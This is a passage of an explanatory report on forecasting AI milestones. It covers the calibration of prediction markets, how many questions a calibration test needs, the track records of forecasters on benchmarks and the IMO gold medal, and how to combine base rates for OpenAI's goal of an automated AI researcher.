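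A forecaster should therefore take a sudden jump in price seriously, especially if several new accounts are buying shortly before a likely announcement. A flat price is weaker evidence that nothing is coming, because OpenAI forbids its staff to trade on confidential information and most of them presumably obey.

### AI systems as traders

Prediction markets let programs place trades, so AI systems can forecast an event and bet on it without a person approving each order. It is hard to tell how much of the trading AI systems do. Polymarket's transactions are public, but the accounts are pseudonymous, and a list of trades doesn't show whether a language model, a simple program or a person chose them. Claims that an AI trader has made large profits can also mislead, since people with a losing system have little reason to publicise it.

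Simulations give firmer evidence of what language models can do as traders, though not of how they perform against people. Maresca's models placed sensible orders and moved their money when returns elsewhere changed, but they did not combine their information very well. Each had seen 200 random draws from the true probability. A trader who simply reported the share of successes in those draws would have been off by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and pooling all ten traders' draws would have reduced the error to about 0.4. The final price in the four-day markets was off by 2.0 points, a larger error than a typical trader would have made by relying on its own draws.

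The models in that simulation had separate information, but in a real market, AI traders built on the same model may read the same news and make the same mistake, so their errors would add up instead of cancelling out. A price set by a thousand such accounts could contain little more information than one forecast from that model.

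## Are market prices calibrated on questions like these?

The cost of waiting for a payout, traders' unequal budgets and their taste for long shots could each push a market price away from the true probability. To measure how far prices are off in practice, researchers have compared them with outcomes for hundreds of thousands of contracts, mostly on sport, cryptocurrencies, politics and the weather, with very few on AI. They generally found that unlikely outcomes were overpriced, but the size of the error depends on the subject, the time left and the method of counting.

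### A formula for correcting prices

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le fitted the equation

logit P = a + b × logit p

Here p is the price, P is the probability that a contract at that price resolves Yes, and the logit is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. If prices are calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1.

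When the slope b is greater than 1, the true probabilities are further from 50% than the prices, so long shots cost too much and favourites too little. When b is less than 1, the prices are too extreme. The intercept a moves every probability in the same direction, towards Yes or towards No.

On Kalshi, the mean slope rose from 0.99 for trades in a contract's last hour to 1.32 for trades more than a month before it closed. To recalibrate a price of 10 cents with b = 1.32 and a = 0, we take the log-odds, ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197, and multiply by 1.32 to get −2.900. Converting back gives

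P = e^(−2.900)/(1 + e^(−2.900)) = 5.2%

So a 10-cent price more than a month ahead would mean a probability of about 5%. With the same correction, 30 cents would mean 25%, 50 cents would still mean 50%, and 90 cents would mean 95%.

Setting the intercept a to zero is a simplification. In Le's groups of political and financial contracts, it was typically about 0.2 above or below zero. An intercept of −0.2 would reduce the 5.2% to 4.3%, and one of +0.2 would increase it to 6.3%. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where a one-cent change has a large effect on the log-odds. The formula therefore has no direct support at 1 or 2 cents, where a very unlikely AI milestone may trade.

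### AI has no category of its own

Le sorted the Kalshi contracts into six subjects, none of them AI. On Polymarket, Le analysed only sports, crypto and politics. Technology launches went into "Other", which held 42.5% of the contracts. A forecaster who wants to correct the price of an AI milestone therefore has to use another subject's slope. The table shows how these slopes correct a 10-cent price more than a month ahead, with a = 0.

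| Subject | Slope on Kalshi | 10 cents becomes | Slope on Polymarket | 10 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 2.1% | 1.34 | 5.0% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 2.2% | 1.08 | 8.5% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 4.7% | | |
| Crypto | 1.36 | 4.8% | 1.07 | 8.7% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 6.7% | | |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 10.8% | | |

This is the reference class problem again, and the choice of class changes the answer by a factor of five. A contract on whether a company will announce AGI might behave like a political one, because traders disagree strongly and the outcome depends on what the company decides to say. One on a benchmark score might behave more like a financial contract, since it depends on a published number. Both comparisons seem plausible, but Le's data can't confirm either.

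A more direct reason for caution is that Le's statistical model did poorly at predicting the slopes for a subject left out of the fit. About half of the variation in the slopes was estimation noise, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. The "more than a month" group also combines contracts that close in five weeks with contracts that close in several years.

Averaging across all markets would not solve this. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that a single curve for all markets can hide differences between subjects and between time horizons. The 1.32 figure is such an average, so it is better to treat it as a rough default than as a measured correction for AI.

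### Contracts with months to run

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied longer-running markets on Intrade, an earlier prediction market platform. Their 1,787 markets opened between 2002 and 2007, and nearly all lasted more than a month. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. In Le's terms, these are slopes of about 1.2 and 1.4. The two studies cover different platforms and decades, so the bias is probably not specific to Kalshi.

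The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. It was also stronger in politics, where only 10.9% of the 20-cent contracts paid out.

Page and Clemen then checked whether traders could have profited from the bias. In the later half of the markets, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it would have earned an average of 9.55%. But a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing, so the bias could persist even if traders knew about it. Intrade paid interest only on balances above $20,000.

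Page and Clemen conclude that a market on an event a year or more away will produce either no price or a biased one. That would cover most AI milestones. The markets in their data lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most, so for a contract with three years to run, the conclusion depends on their theoretical model as well as on the data.

The model also wrongly predicted that the bias would persist at the most extreme prices. Prices very close to 0 and 100 cents were fairly well calibrated, so an unlikely first priced at 2 cents may not need the same correction as one priced at 20.

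### Cheap contracts close to the deadline

More recent evidence on cheap contracts is less reassuring. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts that traded up to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before closing. After fees, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Those who bought contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit.

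A small error in probability can cause heavy losses. As Bürgi and colleagues point out, a contract that costs 5 cents but pays out only 3% of the time loses 40% before fees. Someone who reads its price as a 5% chance is off by two percentage points but has overestimated the probability by two thirds.

With ten days or less to go, traders have little reason to worry about tied-up money, so something else must cause these losses. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced them in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. If the same is true of AI markets, a long shot could stay overpriced until shortly before its deadline. Le's slope of 0.99 in the last hour seems to conflict with this, but Le excluded the cheapest contracts, which make up a large part of Bürgi and colleagues' sample.

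*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports a related pattern in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, with traders betting too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. Markets on whether something will happen for the first time probably also end mostly in No. In Le's formula, this bias would appear as a negative intercept, so a correction that uses only the slope would miss it.

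Whether Polymarket prices appear calibrated depends on how researchers group the contracts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026 to calculate the return on contracts bought for less than 10 cents in three ways.

| What gets equal weight | Average return below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% |
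| Every contract | −6.3% |
| Every event, which may include many related contracts | +4.1% |

The first figure is also imprecise, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

The average return can change sign depending on whether it is taken over contracts or events. In an invented example, one event lists 20 long shots at 5 cents each, and all of them lose, while another lists a single long shot at 5 cents, which wins and returns 1,900%. The average return is about -5% over the 21 contracts and 900% over the two events. For AI milestones, grouping by event is usually better, because five losing contracts with different deadlines for the same AGI announcement are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

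Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe include a technology category, with 4,308 contracts in 1,016 events, which is the closest any of these studies comes to AI. Whether technology contracts showed the usual bias depended on how the purchases were weighted, so the results give no clear reason to raise or lower an AI price. They also found that long shots lost no less money in events where traders can share collateral between outcomes, which is evidence against tied-up money as the main cause of the bias.

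### Does more trading help?

A study in the magazine Asterisk (2026) looked only at markets that might be useful to people other than the traders. It started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, removed categories such as sport, crypto prices and entertainment, and classified the rest with AI tools. This left 6,797 markets, of which 5,703 had resolved. For the resolved markets, the study compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before resolution with the outcomes.

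Markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets, the relationship between trading volume and accuracy was not statistically significant. Bürgi and colleagues similarly found a bias at every level of trading volume in their data on short-dated markets, although it was largest in the least-traded fifth.

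This gives a forecaster some reason to trust a busy, long-running AI market more than a quiet one. It doesn't show that the extra trading caused the accuracy, because people may trade more on questions with better public information. The author runs a company that provides AI forecasters, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

Thinly traded markets can underestimate unlikely events. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged only about $8,000 in trades. According to Asterisk, a week before the Omicron variant hit, the price in one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021. The market resolved Yes. One miss is compatible with good calibration, but it shows that a price can leave out the main risk when that risk is a sudden change.

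### What the markets on AI firsts show

Asterisk counted dozens of markets, with about $25 million in trades, on which company would have the top AI model on a given date. Some company always has the top model, so one outcome must win, and the market resolves on schedule. Kalshi's weekly version also relies on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. Good calibration on such contracts would be little evidence of good calibration on whether AI will do something for the first time.

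Earlier sections discuss few contracts on firsts, and only one of the three prices below comes from a real-money market.

| Question | Platform | Price | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI? | Polymarket (real money) | 14% in May 2026 | The deadline is the end of December |
| Will AI solve a Millennium problem before 2030? | Manifold (play money) | 31% in July 2025 | Three years remain, and OpenAI's proof awaits publication |
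| Will weak AGI arrive by the end of 2025? | Manifold (play money) | 29% at one point before the deadline | The deadline has passed. Metaculus users were still forecasting a date for this milestone in October 2026 |

Kalshi's contracts on an AGI announcement and on the next Millennium Prize also belong here.

Applying Le's mean slope would reduce the 14% price for OpenAI to 8%, while applying the slope for political contracts on Polymarket would reduce it only to 12%. The outcome will do little to help a forecaster choose between these numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the true chance was 14% and that it was 7%. A No had an 86% chance in the first case and a 93% chance in the second, so after a No the forecaster should raise the probability that the price was double the true chance only from 50% to 52%.

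### How many questions would a test need?

To test calibration, we need many contracts at similar prices. Suppose a set of contracts on AI milestones that have never happened all trade at 10 cents, and we want to know whether the true chance of each is 10% or 5%. With 185 independent contracts, we would expect about 18 to resolve Yes if the chance is 10% and about 9 if it is 5%.

We could decide in advance to call the prices too high if 11 or fewer resolve Yes. If the prices are right, this rule would wrongly condemn them about 4% of the time. If they really are twice too high, it would detect the error about 78% of the time. The standard approximation, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the error, gives nearly the same number of questions:

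n = ((1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95))/(0.10 − 0.05))² ≈ 183

The number needed grows quickly as events become less likely.

| Price | True chance | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 20% | About 35 |
| 20 cents | 10% | About 85 |
| 10 cents | 5% | About 185 |
| 2 cents | 1% | About 990 |

Brier scores have the same problem. If the true chance is 5%, always forecasting 10% scores only 0.0025 worse on average than always forecasting 5%.

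AI questions are also far from independent. A single new model can pass several benchmark thresholds in one week, and a halt in training could delay dozens of milestones together. Suppose the questions come in groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The number of questions needed is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which raises it from 185 to about 685.

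The large number of trades in the market studies can mislead for the same reason. When Le accounted for the correlation between trades on the same event, the standard errors became roughly 50 times larger. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so about 2,500 trades carried as much information as one independent observation. Millions of trades on a single AGI contract would provide only one outcome to test the prices against.

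### Which questions to count

A tester also has to decide when a question enters the sample. A question about whether something will happen for the first time can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve No only when the deadline arrives. If the tester counts only questions that have already resolved, the sample includes the early successes but leaves out many questions that will later resolve No.

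For example, suppose 300 questions open on the same day, and each has a 10% chance of resolving Yes by its deadline. A third of them have one year to run, a third have three years and a third have five. With constant hazard rates, this is what we would expect after one year:

| Length of window | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 years | 3.5 | 0 | 96.5 |
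| 5 years | 2.1 | 0 | 97.9 |
| Total | 15.5 | 90 | 194.5 |

Of the questions that have resolved, 15.5 out of 105.5 are Yes, or 14.7%. Against that rate, correct prices of 10 cents would look too low, and prices of 15 cents, which are 50% too high, would look almost perfect. Counting only resolved questions can therefore hide the bias that the other studies lead us to expect.

This problem could affect the large studies to different degrees. Le's Polymarket data contain only resolved contracts. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, 9.5% of the money spent on technology contracts was in markets that had not resolved by the end of March 2026. They warn that their results for recent purchases describe markets that resolved quickly. The problem is small for elections and football matches, which have fixed dates, but it could be large for AI firsts.

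Sorting prices by the time left until a contract closes can create the opposite error. Suppose many contracts have two months to run, are correctly priced at 10 cents, and close as soon as the event happens. About half of the events that occur will occur in the first month, and a researcher will file the prices of those contracts under "less than a month". Only 5.1% of the contracts left in the "more than a month" group will resolve Yes, so their correct price will look about twice as high as it should be. If the contracts have a year to run, 9.2% of those left will resolve Yes, so the error is much smaller. A forecaster can't sort prices this way in advance, because nobody knows which contracts will close early.

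Researchers can avoid both errors by recording the price on a date chosen beforehand, sorting contracts by their original deadlines, and including each contract only after its deadline has passed, even if it resolved Yes long before. A set of five-year questions about AI that opened in 2026 therefore couldn't be tested fairly until 2031.

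## Have forecasters of AI firsts been too cautious or too bold?

The Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

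Four of those were about what AI systems can do. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI systems later reached, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
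| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected too little progress on all four. The four results all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts a 1 in 500 chance.

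The olympiad question also makes the record look a little worse than it was. Forecasters had to predict the year in which an AI system would win gold, so the question could resolve by mid-2025 only if that happened early. Without it, the averages are 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts. If these are the probabilities they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. On three related questions, the experts' 30% is a fairly mild miss, while the superforecasters' 12% is a serious one.

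The experts may have done better on AI because they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, not necessarily because they understood AI better. They also expected faster progress on climate technology, and there their forecasts were worse. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

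Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. For a first, predicting no change means predicting that it won't happen. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but it would have failed completely on the four AI questions.

### The olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled that in 2021 he predicted AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

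The best-known forecasts of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) came from two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold | Squared gap after a Yes |
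|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Subject experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold market on the same disagreement | Early 2025 | About 82% | 0.03 |
| The same market | Shortly before the 2025 contest | About 45% | 0.30 |

Christiano calculated beforehand that the outcome could prove little. Yudkowsky put the probability of a Yes at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so a Yes favours Yudkowsky by two to one. A No would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one.

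His later comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* explains the forecast and is more useful than the score. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, without any news about AI, because he looked at Olympiad problems and at the number of points a medal required. He blames a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines. He also says that AI's public progress in mathematics over the following years came near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so studying the problems and the medal threshold corrected only part of his error.

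The market price shows how much a verdict on forecasters can depend on when someone checks. Traders paid over 80 cents for Yes early in 2025, after OpenAI's reasoning models had appeared, but the price had fallen to about 45 cents by July. The market would have looked nearly right to anyone who scored it in the spring, but too cautious just before the contest.

A forecast from the same month was wrong about which kind of system would succeed. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) gave a 70% chance of gold to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised system for writing formal proofs. It predicted that general language models would most likely solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either find a truly creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Both companies' models solved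 problem 3.

Even so, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued a few weeks later that the medals were weak evidence of progress, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve and the sixth was far harder. A gold medal does depend on which problems the organisers choose and how well the students do that year, and a forecasting question that covers several contests needs only one favourable year to resolve yes. Forecasters who carefully assessed AI's mathematical ability but ignored this luck would have set the probability too low.

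### Which gold medal counted?

Christiano accepted the result, and the Manifold market resolved Yes. His unusually detailed conditions required the AI system to finish within the students' time limit, gave no credit for partial solutions, and let a company grade its own work if the grading looked defensible. The last condition mattered for OpenAI, which had asked three former medallists to mark its model's proofs, whereas the olympiad's president had confirmed DeepMind's score.

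The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. He pointed out that the same students could do far better if they had several days per problem, hints from the team leader, or the option of withdrawing silently after a bad attempt. His warning applies to AI scores generally, but a forecaster on Manifold only had to predict Christiano's verdict.

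Other questions about the same contest had different requirements:

- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on 29 July, because people outside the companies had to be able to run the system.
- Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows that Polymarket's contract relied on two outside bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, to demonstrate a win. In late trading, Yes cost 0.1 cents, although both companies had announced gold-level scores.
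- Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* required verification by the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the other prize.

Yudkowsky had noticed the problem with the Grand Challenge's rules in 2021, which required developers to release the AI system as open source before the contest. He said this kind of requirement can make a prediction technically fail even when AI has the ability. The winner of a $500 wager avoided this problem in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, which took its conditions from a Metaculus question but dropped the open-source requirement.

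That requirement also makes some of Metaculus' forecasts hard to score. In October 2024, the median forecast from 281 people on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026. In March 2025, the median forecast from 15 people on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. Neither date was necessarily too late, because the models that reached gold in July 2025 were unreleased.

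Traders also argued about whether old contests should count. In the comments on the main Manifold market, one proposed testing OpenAI's o3 on the 2024 problems and resolving the question early if it reached gold. Another objected that the system had to exist before the contest, since a newer model might have seen the answers in training. Christiano settled the dispute by replying that he would judge on the 2025 contest alone.

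### Forecasts one year ahead

The LEAP panel's forecast for a hard programming test suggests that forecasters can be far too cautious even over periods shorter than the three years between the tournament's forecasts and their resolution.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast almost immediately, scoring 33% on one quarterly set of problems. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

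A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 had added only two to the total.

Chance matters a lot with so few problems. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get at least five out of 15 right in about 5% of attempts. If ten equally good models each took an independent test of this size, the chance that at least one would get at least five right is 39%. LEAP's question counts the best score, so panellists had to allow for luck as well as progress. The 14% forecast was clearly too low under the question's rules, but the experts' error about AI ability may have been smaller than the gap between 14% and 33%.

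A larger test suggests smaller errors. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column divides the actual gain by the predicted gain. Both gains start from the scores that followed o3's announcement, where the survey gave them.

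| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

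Progress was slightly faster than predicted on two benchmarks, much faster on two and slower on one. On Cybench, many forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these could draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Others had called the test hard without extrapolating the trend in its scores.

The one forecast that was too high may have missed partly because the test was flawed. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%. A forecast of 88% could therefore have been too high for the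 published score even if it was a reasonable estimate of what AI systems would be able to do.

FrontierMath shows how a benchmark can change after forecasts are made. Tier 4, its hardest part, launched in July 2025, months after the survey, and the best score at launch was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The set was corrected because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Anyone scoring a long-range forecast of "saturation" therefore has to check whether it refers to Tier 4 or the whole benchmark, which version it means, and what score counts as saturation.

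The survey's participants weren't typical. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This might explain why they were less cautious than the LEAP panel. But those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the survey's questions than those who expected them later.

### Metaculus' record on AI

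Metaculus has the longest record on AI questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament Metaculus ran from December 2018 to December 2019 with the AI Index, which tracks the field. Forecasters made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions, and their average Brier score on the questions that had resolved by then was 0.146.

The early forecasts may have been too bold. On 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a set date, the median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the questions were independent, the chance of so few would be about 2.5%. The questions weren't fully independent, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

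In 2023, a critic argued that Metaculus' forecasts on AI were "near chance", because they had a Brier score of 0.237 on a selection of yes-or-no questions. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 64 such questions that had resolved, on which the community had scored 0.207. A version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Metaculus also simulated outcomes on the assumption that every community forecast was the true probability. The score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can't reliably predict events with a chance near 50%.

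That is a good answer to the claim that the forecasts were worthless, but beating 0.25 isn't difficult. If 30% of a set of questions resolve Yes, someone who says 30% every time scores 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual questions. The Brier score also doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too low from forecasts that are too high. A forecaster who gives 20% to events that happen half the time gets the same average score as one who gives them 80%, so we can't tell from a score of 0.207 whether the community was too cautious or too bold.

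Numerical forecasts can show the direction of any bias, because each answer can be compared with the range forecasters predicted. If forecasters are unbiased, answers should fall below the median as often as above it, and a tenth of them should fall in each tenth of the predicted distribution. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a review that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving also published, applied this test to a later Metaculus tournament and found no evidence of bias overall. It also found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead.

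When forecasters in that tournament expected too much, they tended to miss by a wide margin. The answer was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. A set of forecasts that is balanced overall can therefore still include some very overconfident ones.

Questions that ask for a date are harder to use. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) asked Metaculus forecasters about the informatics olympiad, a programming contest. The community predicted 28 November 2025, and the question resolved as 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier. But the question could have stayed open until 2079. As with market contracts, counting only resolved questions over-represents early successes and makes forecasters look too cautious.

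### Predictions that came too early

People have expected AI firsts too soon since the field began. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost three decades after their deadline.

Driverless cars are a more recent example. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. In October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a small driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. A question about a million cars would have resolved No for 2020, even though one about the first such service would have resolved Yes. Forecasters who see a working demonstration can easily underestimate how long it takes to make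 a system reliable, legal and cheap enough for wide use.

These examples show that confident experts can be wrong by years or decades, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. People remember these predictions because they failed, and Simon, Newell and Musk all had reasons to promote the technology.

A set of predictions made and graded together is a better test. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. They later graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event predicted for 24 months after publication would take about 37 months. However, the grade covers less than one year, and METR's later evidence of faster progress at Anthropic led the group to move its forecast dates earlier.

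Whether forecasters look too cautious or too bold about 2025 therefore depends on which forecasts we look at. *AI 2027* predicted too much progress, the AI Digest survey was about right on several benchmarks, and the superforecasters of 2022 predicted far too little.

### Does the kind of question matter?

When forecasts of benchmark thresholds have been far off, they have mostly been too cautious, at least since 2022. General panels, such as the tournament's superforecasters and LEAP's experts, have made the worst errors. The AI Digest results suggest that people who follow the field closely and extend existing trends can do much better. It would be reasonable to raise a general panel's benchmark forecast, but raising a trend-based forecast by the same amount would probably overshoot.

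Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have been both too cautious and too bold. According to Epoch AI, the survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But threefold growth, at the high end of what many forecasters expected, would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. The same forecasters were too bold about public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

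The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, so these firsts depended on what the company declared. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved Yes, and the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. Three outcomes are too few to establish a bias.

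Forecasts about named problems have hardly any track record. Most of the Millennium Prize forecasts discussed earlier are still unresolved, and the proofs announced in late 2026 came from one short burst of progress, so they are a poor guide to how soon AI will solve the next problem.

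## How can base rates, trends and prices be combined into one forecast?

OpenAI has said it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is 16 months away as of early December 2026. A forecaster can estimate the chance of success from a base rate, a trend, a market price or other people's forecasts. These sources give different answers, so the last step is to combine them into one probability.

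### Two versions of the question

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal in October 2025, together with an easier one, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the 2028 goal to mean an AI system that handles entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI has since described it more loosely. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with human researchers. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

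By one measure, OpenAI has already reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, so agents were already putting in about three quarters of the hours. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who judges it, and it helps to forecast two versions:

- Company version: by 31 March 2028, OpenAI publicly states that it has built an automated AI researcher, by whatever measure it chooses.
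- Evaluator version: by the same date, an outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's systems publishes a finding that they complete at least half of research projects that would take a skilled person a month (160 hours), with no human help after the initial instructions.

The evaluator version needs a fixed threshold because research automation is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of such an evaluation. METR could publish its main conclusions despite Anthropic's redactions, and the evaluator version would likewise resolve on a published conclusion even if the evidence stayed secret.

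### The base rate

The natural reference class is technical goals that AI companies publicly set for a date that has now passed. One of OpenAI's two goals qualifies so far. In September 2026 the company said it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". For the company version, that counts as one success in one attempt, so Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. For the evaluator version, the intern goal counts as a failure because the claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements, and the same rule gives 1/3.

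A wider class could include Elon Musk's missed promise of a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. The estimates then fall to 1/2 and 1/4, though adding a promise that is famous for failing biases them downwards. Averaging the narrow and wide classes on the log-odds scale gives 59% for the company version and 29% for the evaluator version. Both numbers come mostly from Laplace's prior because there are so few cases. A full count of company targets, including any that companies quietly dropped, would be much better evidence.

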